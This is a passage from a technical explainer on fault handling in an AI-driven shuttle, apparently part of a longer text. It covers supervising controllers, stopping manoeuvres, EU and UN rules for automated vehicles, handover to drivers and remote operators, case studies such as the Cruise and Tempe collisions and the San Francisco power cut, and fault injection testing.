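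The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18% more often when the monitor was active. Further training had mainly removed mistakes that the monitor could have caught anyway, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent.

An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with the second version still applied to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. The shuttle's engineers could make the same error if they tested the supervising controller once and reused its coverage figure after every update to the network.

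Terrosi and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to real cars. Their simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than any vehicle on public roads could. The simulation also left out crashes that the monitor could cause, for example by braking sharply in front of another vehicle. The result shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

The switching rule's guarantee covers anything the AI controller does, as long as the assumptions hold. But further training can change how often the shuttle encounters situations outside those assumptions, such as an obstacle too low for the laser scanners to detect. The engineers therefore have to test each updated network together with the supervising controller.

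## What the supervising controller can do

When the supervising controller intervenes, it can choose from several actions, including a full stop. A sensible rule is to take the mildest action that keeps the machine safe and takes effect in time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, allows a range of responses, including temporary speed reductions, stopping manoeuvres, collision avoidance and remote intervention.

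### Recording, recomputing and restarting

The mildest action is to record the fault and keep driving. This suits faults that a safety mechanism has already handled, such as a corrected one-bit memory error. Recording takes a few milliseconds at most and needs only a clock and a memory that keeps its contents without power.

The danger is that a second bit fails in the same word before anyone reads the log. The log can also lose evidence, because each new entry replaces the oldest once the memory is full. If a defective memory cell causes one correction per trajectory, the shuttle writes 72,000 entries an hour. Counting the corrections at each address avoids this loss.

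The EU rules require the vehicle to record every failure, every minimal risk manoeuvre, and the start and end of every emergency operation. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second. If the entries are also in order, they show which event came first. But the shuttle goes from fault to braking in less than half a second, so its engineers would need a separate log in milliseconds to find out which step was slow.

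If the fault is a passing error in the calculation, the AI computer can repeat the calculation. The satellite accelerator built by Tedeschi and colleagues repeats a small part of a layer in about 5 microseconds, but on an ordinary chip the software has to run the whole network again. If one run takes 40 ms, the second result comes 80 ms after the picture, and the shuttle follows its previous trajectory for another cycle, travelling about 70 cm.

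A repeat rarely helps against a permanent fault or a corrupted weight, and it takes time. With three confirming checks, the time budget leaves 120 ms to spare, enough for two extra cycles but not three. The engineers can avoid the delay by counting the repeat as one of the confirming checks.

The supervising controller can reload corrupted weights or restart a hung program. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h, its weights occupy 100 megabytes, and the storage delivers 500 megabytes a second. Reloading the weights takes 0.2 seconds, in which the shuttle misses four trajectories and travels 2.8 metres. Restarting the whole computer might take 20 seconds, in which the shuttle would travel 278 metres. The shuttle's fallback controller can only brake, so the shuttle has to stop before its AI computer restarts.

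A restart needs an undamaged copy of the software and weights, and it erases the program's data about its surroundings. If a child walked behind a parked van a moment earlier, the restarted software has no record of the child. A restart also does little to help with a systematic fault, because the same input will probably crash the program again. The designers could allow one restart per journey and treat a second failure as permanent.

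### Driving on with reduced ability

If a vehicle has a redundant channel (a second set of sensors, computing and controls that can drive it), the supervising controller can switch to it when the main channel has a permanent fault. The switch takes about one cycle, or 50 ms, if the redundant channel is already running, and seconds if it has to start up first. The redundant channel needs its own power supply and a working connection to the steering and brakes.

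The switch itself can cause harm. If the two channels' estimates of the shuttle's position in its lane differ by 30 cm, the second channel will correct an error that the first had not detected as soon as it takes over, and the steering will jerk. To prevent this, the second channel can start its new trajectory from the current steering angle and remove the difference over a second or two. It is worse if a faulty check triggers a switch away from a healthy channel, because this needlessly leaves the vehicle without a backup.

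Lowering the speed suits gradual problems, such as a dirty camera or a run of unfamiliar pictures. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres, which is too slow for an immediate danger. But at 30 km/h, the clear road required by the switching rule falls from 29.9 to 12.2 metres, and the energy of a collision falls to 36% of its value at 50 km/h.

The supervising controller can also narrow the operational design domain. A shuttle with a weak headlamp might continue only in daylight, and one with a failed rear camera might finish its journey but not reverse. These restrictions leave the AI controller in charge, so everything it needs for the remaining conditions must still work. They do little about a network that overlooks a person regardless of the shuttle's speed. A shuttle moving very slowly on a fast road may also lead other drivers to overtake dangerously.

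### Ways of stopping

A minimal risk manoeuvre automatically brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It is the usual response when the vehicle can no longer perform the whole driving task or is about to leave its operational design domain. The simplest version is a gradual stop in the vehicle's own lane, which needs brakes, steering and some way of following the lane. Pulling over to the roadside also requires a view of the space beside the vehicle, and driving to a lay-by requires nearly everything that normal driving does.

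Immediate braking is for an imminent collision, or for a critical fault that leaves no trustworthy trajectory to follow. It needs less equipment than the other manoeuvres but is harsher on everyone nearby. From 50 km/h, and not counting the 200 ms before the brakes respond, the shuttle's options compare as follows:

| Way of stopping | Deceleration | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop for standing passengers | 2.4 m/s² | 5.8 s | 40 m |
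| Minimal risk manoeuvre at the normal EU limit | 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 24 m |
| Immediate braking on a dry road | 8 m/s² | 1.7 s | 12 m |
| Drive motor off, no brakes | about 0.2 m/s² | 69 s | 480 m |

The gentler stops also protect the traffic behind. Suppose a car follows at the same speed, can brake at 8 m/s², and has a driver who takes one second to react. To avoid hitting the shuttle, the car needs a gap of 14 metres if the shuttle also brakes at 8 m/s², but only 4 metres if the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s².

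Gentle braking can be the wrong choice if the steering has failed. Suppose the wheels are stuck straight ahead as the shuttle enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres. Including the brake delay, the shuttle needs 27 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and ends up about 1.8 metres off its path, which is more than the 70 cm of room it has on either side. At 8 m/s² it stops after 15 metres, about 55 cm off its path, and stays in its lane.

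Removing power is the most drastic action, and its effect depends on which power the controller cuts. Disconnecting the shuttle's drive motor takes only milliseconds and is the right response if the motor keeps driving the shuttle despite commands to stop. But the shuttle then coasts for almost half a kilometre unless the brakes still work. Disconnecting the whole electrical system could disable both the brakes and the steering. Some vehicles have brakes that are held open by power and closed by springs, and these engage when the power fails.

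The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 likewise distinguishes between cutting a factory machine's power at once, cutting it after a controlled stop, and stopping the machine with the power still on. A conveyor can usually lose power immediately. A robot arm holding a heavy part may drop or lower it onto someone if its motors lose power, so it needs a controlled stop or a mechanical brake.

### Matching the action to the fault

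The shuttle's engineers might assign the actions as follows, on the assumption that they have added a second channel that can steer as well as brake:

| Fault class | Action | If the action fails or the fault returns |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected memory error | Record | Replace the memory after the journey |
| Passing calculation error | Recompute once | Switch channels |
| Corrupted weights or a hung program | Switch channels, then reload or restart | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
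| Permanent fault in the main channel | Switch channels | Brake in lane |
| Degraded sensor or unfamiliar scene | Lower the speed | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Conditions outside the operational design domain | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Brake in lane |
| Imminent collision | Brake at once | Steer around the obstacle if the space is clear |
| Motor that ignores commands | Cut drive power and brake | Apply the parking brake |
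| Contact with a person or an unidentified object | Brake and stay put | Cut drive power |

Faults can combine, so before the supervising controller starts an action, it has to check that the functions the action needs still work. It also needs a deadline for each action, so that a failed restart doesn't use up the time required for a stop.

### The lay-by or the live lane

Suppose the shuttle's main channel fails on a busy road and the nearest lay-by is 60 seconds away. The second channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that it fails on the way is:

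10⁻⁵ per hour × 60/3,600 hours ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in six million. The alternative is to stop in the lane and wait for help. If the wait lasts ten minutes, and the chance that another vehicle hits the shuttle is one in 100,000 per minute, the chance of a collision during the wait is about one in 10,000. Stopping would then be 600 times as likely to end in an accident as driving on. The collision figure is invented for this example. The engineers would have to estimate it for the actual road, since a quiet street and a motorway could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

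If their main channels also fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the 1,000 shuttles from the earlier example would have about 58 main-channel failures a year. If every affected shuttle stopped in the lane, the operator should expect a collision about once every 170 years. If every affected shuttle drove to a lay-by instead, the second channel would fail on the way about once every 100,000 years.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the second channel is healthy. Let *q* be the chance that the original fault has damaged it too. Driving on is then the better choice only if:

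*q* + 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ < 10⁻⁴

The limit for *q* is very close to 0.01%. The engineers could probably justify such a low figure for a flipped bit in a memory that only the main channel uses, but not for a fault in the power supply or a warning that nobody can explain. In those cases, the shuttle should stop where it is. The inequality also treats both accidents as equally serious. Driving to the lay-by at 20 km/h would make a failure on the way less harmful, but the drive would take three times as long if the 60 seconds assumed a speed of 60 km/h.

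Designers can use the same formula to limit how long emergency operation lasts. If they accept a probability of 10⁻⁶ that the second channel fails during an emergency, the shuttle may drive on that channel for 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

### Machines that cannot stop

Engineers can make the shuttle fail-safe for many faults because standing still is usually less dangerous than driving. A delivery drone 50 metres above a street has no comparable option. If its supervising controller cut the motors, the drone would hit the ground 3.2 seconds later at about 113 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering drains the battery, so it only postpones the landing.

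The drone has to be fail-operational, and that affects its mechanical design as well as its computers. Suppose its rotors normally run at half their maximum thrust. When one fails, the simplest way to keep the drone level is to switch off the opposite rotor too. The remaining rotors then have to carry the whole weight:

| Number of rotors | Still running | Average thrust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% |
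| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 6 | 67% |

A four-rotor drone with only two rotors still running has no thrust left for steering or gusts. It also starts to spin, because both rotors turn in the same direction. A drone with six or eight rotors can still fly to a clear spot and land, but no software can provide this ability if the designers chose too few rotors.

The control computers need similar reserves. A fail-safe design needs only one channel and a check that can shut it down, but a fail-operational design needs three channels that vote or two self-checking ones. The drone also needs spare batteries and wiring.

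On a drone, the mild actions are to slow down, fly home or land at the nearest clear place. Opening a parachute is more drastic, and is an option only if the drone is high enough for it to open. Cutting the motors in the air makes sense only when continued flight would be worse, for example if a drone that no longer obeys commands is over an empty field and heading for an airport.

The lay-by calculation also applies to airliners, over much longer journeys. US rules allow twin-engined aircraft to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport if their type of engine shuts down in flight no more than 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10⁻⁵, about 360 times the shuttle's figure for the lay-by. Regulators can accept this risk because the first shutdown is also rare. On a ten-hour flight, the chance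 that either engine stops is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the chance of losing both would be around 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the failures were independent. They aren't always independent, since contaminated fuel can stop both engines.

### What EU law requires after a failure

Fully automated vehicles need EU type approval before a manufacturer can sell them. Under point 4 of Annex II of the type-approval regulation, the vehicle must diagnose its own faults and determine whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a fault doesn't significantly affect the driving, the vehicle must respond safely but may continue. If the fault prevents it from performing the driving task, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

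The vehicle must also signal a major failure immediately to the people on board, to an operator where there is one, and to other road users, for example with its hazard lights. When the fault affects the brakes or steering, as in the shuttle with stuck steering, the manoeuvre must allow for the performance that remains.

Point 5 requires the vehicle to slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The system should aim to command a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. The limit applies to the commanded deceleration, which a vehicle on ice may not achieve.

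In normal driving, vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers have a stricter limit of 2.4 m/s² on combined sideways and lengthways acceleration, unless specific traffic rules provide otherwise. If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² in a bend that causes 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the combined value is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m/s², slightly over the limit. The European Commission accepts that emergency operation may exceed this limit. The shuttle's designers therefore have to decide which faults justify exceeding it, since doing so could throw a standing passenger off balance.

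The regulation gives no formula for the safest possible place and no maximum time for reaching it. A manufacturer therefore has to do its own calculations, like the one for the lay-by, and defend them to the approval authority.

After stopping, the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only once self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Self-checks may be enough after a memory error, but after a misjudgement, reliable confirmation would have to come from a person or a change in conditions.

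The rules also allow the vehicle to stop first and clear the lane afterwards. At an operator's request, a stopped vehicle may use the functions that still work to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, it would reach a lay-by 60 metres away in 36 seconds.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several definitions and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it did not change Annex II, so points 4 and 5 still apply in their original wording. The new annex limits these parking systems to 30 km/h and requires them to go directly to a minimal risk condition if they recognise damage to the vehicle or misuse. It also allows for passing glitches. If a vehicle stops because a brief error in its estimated position made it seem to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed its position.

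### The UN rules of 2026

Rules similar to the EU's will soon apply much more widely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted its first rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The forum voted twice because the rules fall under two international agreements with different members. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the two sets of rules are identical.

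UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China. That agreement has no mutual recognition, and its members have to write the rules into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country may adopt all or part of the text and must give written reasons if it finds it can't.

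Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation is therefore likely to take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast roughly one month, which doesn't fit that timetable.

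The rules distinguish features that rely on a person to take over (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2). *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the fallback for ADSF-1. If no user is available, or the user doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The shuttle would count as ADSF-2 and would have to reach that condition without asking anyone.

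Negotiators were still adjusting the details shortly before the vote. A May proposal to amend the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the deceleration for this fallback at 4 m/s², the same figure as in the EU. In June, GlobalAutoRegs listed another proposal, on how a feature responds to failures. The possible responses were fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and removing driving functions. These correspond closely to switching channels, narrowing the operational design domain and stopping.

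It is less clear whether both types of feature must reach an equally safe stopping place. The engineering association SAE proposed wording for the accompanying guidance that would have both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), this would correct a claim that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal, made four days later, to delete an explanation of how the two types differ, on the grounds that the working group had not fully explored the question.

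The UN approach leaves much of the choice to the manufacturer. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The shuttle's maker would have to argue that its table of faults and actions is sound, and the approval authority would judge the argument.

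### The Cruise collision

A minimal risk manoeuvre seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h, before it stopped again.

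Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report to NHTSA, it attributed the second movement to its collision detection software, which had classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras, but the software did not recognise and track her. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

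The car's brakes, steering and motor all worked, but its software assessed the situation incorrectly. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a scrape with another car. A supervising controller that checked only whether the road ahead was clear would have approved the manoeuvre, because the danger was underneath the car.

In the lay-by example, pulling over avoids the risk of standing in the lane, which was 10⁻⁴. If an injury from dragging counts as equally serious, the shuttle should move only when the chance that someone is under it or caught against it is below one in 10,000. After hitting something unidentified in a town, it has no basis for such confidence and should stay where it is. Cruise followed the same reasoning when it updated its software to keep the car stationary after collisions of this kind.

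The EU rule for accidents leaves room for the same mistake. After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission defines that manoeuvre by its purpose of stopping safely, so a vehicle that stays where it is can comply, but so could one whose designer took the term to mean pulling over. The UN text doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, as SAE noted in comments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

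The shuttle's designers can close this gap by treating contact as a separate class of fault. After any unexplained jolt, the supervising controller would hold the brakes and block the drive motor. It would release them only after a person, or cameras beneath and beside the vehicle, had confirmed that nobody was there.

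## Warning and handing over to people

A person can help with a fault only if the machine can keep itself safe until the person has understood the situation and acted:

time the machine can stay safe unaided > time to notice the warning + time to take over

The shuttle has 500 ms between a dangerous fault and a hazardous event. Nobody can notice a warning, look up and brake in that time, so the supervising controller has to respond first. People are more useful for slower problems, such as a street that the police have closed, and for deciding whether the machine may move again after it has stopped.

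### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a handover step by step. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. The timings below have applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, and none of its summaries mentions a change to these timings.

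1. **Self-check.** The system continuously checks for failures and for any loss of sensor range. For example, it can confirm after each start that it has detected an object at least as far away as the range the manufacturer declared.
2. **Transition demand.** If a failure means that the system can no longer meet the regulation, it immediately asks the driver to take over, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also stops any film or game on the built-in screens.
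3. **Escalation.** After 4 seconds at the latest, the system intensifies the demand and adds a warning that the driver can feel, unless the vehicle is standing still.
4. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system brings the vehicle to a stop. It may start doing so no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

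Severe failures include the loss of the power supply, a brake failure and the failure of an essential control unit. The loss of a single sensor isn't severe unless something else also makes driving unsafe.

The system has to keep driving during the transition, and it covers a long distance. The table assumes a constant speed until the manoeuvre begins, and then braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit:

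| Distance since the demand began | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest escalation (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the manoeuvre (10 s) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

A car that relies on its driver in this way must still be fail-operational for at least 10 seconds after most failures, so it still needs the second channel.

The system also monitors the driver. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. When it judges the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds can pass before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 kilometres in that time.

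If the driver grabs the wheel during a transition demand, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before ending the demand. It can do this, for example, by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This prevents the system from handing control to someone who has just woken up and reached for the wheel by reflex.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Most of the experiments used driving simulators and measured the time from the request until the driver first intervened, for example by steering or braking. The 520 average times ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised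 a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice suggests that someone who hasn't had to take over for months will take longer than these averages.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway. The median time to take over was about 4.5 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers faced no emergency, so the longest times probably overstate the delay in a real one. Even so, a car following Regulation No. 157 could have stopped before the slowest driver took over.

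Drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily drive well. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers who were using a tablet either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers given less time decided faster but generally reacted less well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people to take hold of the wheel, but some will still be driving badly half a minute later.

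### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | Event |
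|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises the danger but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The vehicle begins to slow down gently, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver takes control by steering |

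Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. The delay served the same purpose as the shuttle's confirming checks, but it was twice as long as the shuttle's whole fault-tolerant time interval. The software also did not brake at full force if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene in such cases, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

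An alert at that point would probably have come too late for a distracted driver, since the average takeover time in the review by Zhang and colleagues is more than twice the 1.2 seconds that remained. Immediate braking would have helped more. If the brakes had taken 200 ms to respond and then slowed the car at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 38 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Someone who watches a system work correctly for hours tends to stop paying close attention, and a late alert can't make up for that inattention.

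The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system that could have served as an independent supervisor, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, the car's own safety systems prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

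### What remote operators can do

The shuttle has no driver, so the person who helps it has to work from a control centre. In early 2026, seven companies described their remote operators in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks ask for help when a human's judgement would be useful, such as at an unusual road closure. The letters from the other companies describe similar arrangements, but the operators' powers differ:

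| Company | What the operator may do | What happens without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, but never drive the truck | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | The car looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself |
| Tesla | Change the path, restart systems and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | The letter does not describe this case |

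Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph (3 km/h), but as of February 2026 its staff had used it only in training. Waymo's agents don't watch particular vehicles. They wait in a pool, answer a request within seconds and return to the pool. A Zoox operator can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors detect. The operator can also see the vehicle's planned next move, and so can correct a bad plan before the vehicle carries it out.

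Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. At 250 ms each way, sending a picture from the shuttle and receiving the operator's reply would take 500 ms. This would use up the whole fault-tolerant time interval, leaving the operator no time to think.

Delay matters much less if the operator only gives advice and the vehicle keeps driving itself. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but finds no established limit for remote advice. May Mobility reported a worst delay of 500 ms. An operator giving advice usually needs longer to understand the scene than the network needs to transmit it, so a faster network would help only slightly.

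The supervising controller already treats silence from the AI computer as a warning, and it should treat a lost connection the same way. But a vehicle that asked for help because it can't find a safe path may also be unable to pull over, and it may then have to wait in the traffic lane.

The companies' main safeguard against bad advice is that the vehicle can reject it. The senator's report describes an NTSB investigation of an incident in which this safeguard failed. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. This weakness is partly inherent, because a vehicle that requests help with a situation it can't resolve has little basis for rejecting a wrong reply. The shuttle's supervising controller can check a suggested path for collisions, but it would need a separate rule to stop for school buses.

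It is hard to judge how much these vehicles depend on people, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often operators intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an operator for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

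A remote support service that copes on ordinary days can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one request an hour, the requests keep 25 agents busy. If 800 cars send requests at the same moment, 70 free agents need about six minutes to answer them all. The outage was a common-cause failure of the human backup, because one event made hundreds of vehicles need it at the same time.

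Waymo's account leaves out the scale of the problem, but ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so on average each stopped about twice.

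According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff and emergency crews had trouble reaching Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond. The company also couldn't respond quickly to requests from its own vehicles.

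Waymo was also slow to reduce the demand. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a republished San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that the company was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 p.m. Zoox's letter describes a rule that might have helped: make fewer vehicles available when operators are overloaded. In a power cut, such a rule has to take effect early, because cars already stuck at junctions still need answers from operators.

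Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if operators treat each vehicle separately. One person with a map of all the stopped cars might have cleared a junction faster than several operators handling one car each.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes many unnecessary questions, but helps only in emergencies that Waymo has anticipated. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. The engineer Philip Koopman wants regulators to require proof that the vehicles could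 handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

### Alarm fatigue

Even without an emergency, people stop responding properly when they receive too many warnings. Hospitals have studied this problem, called alarm fatigue, for years. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers the alarms of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers examined, 89% were false.

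Ignoring some alarms is a fairly rational response to such numbers. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) varied the share of alarms that were true. About 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. If half the alarms were true, these people responded to about half, including some of the false ones.

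The shuttle's monitors would produce far worse odds. In the earlier example, 4.7 false warnings an hour passed the five-check filter. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles would send its operators 4,700 false warnings an hour. If each shuttle made one dangerous mistake every 100 hours, there would be only 10 real warnings an hour. At 30 seconds each, the false warnings alone would occupy 39 operators. An operator whose response rate matched the share of warnings that were real would respond to about one in 470.

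### What to tell people

Telling people about every degradation may still be worthwhile. A person may see a connection that the software misses, for instance that five shuttles reported dirty cameras after passing the same building site. Someone who already knows that a sensor is weak is also less surprised when the vehicle sends a request for help. And if designers decide which problems to report, they may leave out one they have misunderstood.

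There is a stronger case for limiting live alerts to what people can act on. A remote operator can do nothing about a corrected memory error, and reading about it leaves less time to help a vehicle stuck at a junction. The shuttle can log the error instead, so that a maintenance engineer can look for patterns the next morning. Regulation No. 157 also allows a car to prioritise handover warnings over its other warnings.

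Designers can misuse this principle by delaying an alert until the danger is certain. At Tempe, the alert came when the danger was beyond doubt and the safety driver had 0.2 seconds left. A useful alert has to come while the person still has time to act, which means accepting some false alerts. If a shuttle's camera is getting dirty, an operator has minutes to inspect the picture and send the vehicle to a depot, so an early, uncertain alert is worthwhile. If the shuttle is 20 metres from a pedestrian, the supervising controller should brake first and alert the operator afterwards.

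The operator should also get one alert per decision rather than one per vehicle. When 300 shuttles reach traffic lights that are out, the operator needs a single message with a list of the shuttles and a request to let them treat the junctions as four-way stops. Passengers need even less information. Before a planned stop, the shuttle can tell them to hold on, and once it has stopped, it should tell them whether to stay inside and how to reach a person.

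## Testing whether faults are caught and handled

The shuttle's 99% coverage and 380 ms response are design figures until its engineers cause faults on purpose and measure how the system responds. This technique is called fault injection. Waiting for real faults would take too long, since a single AI computer may run for decades without one.

### How to inject a fault

For the corrupted weight from the earlier examples, the procedure might look like this:

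1. The engineers choose a fault model, a simplified description of what goes wrong. Here, one stored bit flips. Other fault models include a bit stuck at 0, a lost message and a camera picture that arrives two seconds late.
2. They choose a place and a moment, such as the highest exponent bit of one weight, just as the shuttle enters a bend.
3. They run the same drive three times: without the fault, with the fault but with the safety mechanisms switched off, and with both the fault and the safety mechanisms.
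4. They compare the three runs and classify the result.

| Result | What happens in the shuttle | Effect on measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Even without protection, the trajectory hardly changes | None, because the fault is harmless |
| Detected in time | The brakes respond within 500 ms | Counts as a success |
| Detected too late | A warning arrives, but the brakes respond after 700 ms | Counts as a miss |
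| Missed | The shuttle leaves its lane without a warning | Counts as a miss |

The unprotected run shows whether a detected fault would have done any harm. Without it, a check that raises alarms about harmless faults would seem to have excellent coverage. A harmful fault can also seem harmless if the drive is too short. For example, a fault that weakens the brakes has no effect until the shuttle brakes, so it would count as masked in a ten-second test on an empty road.

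### Where to inject it

| Method | Realism | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
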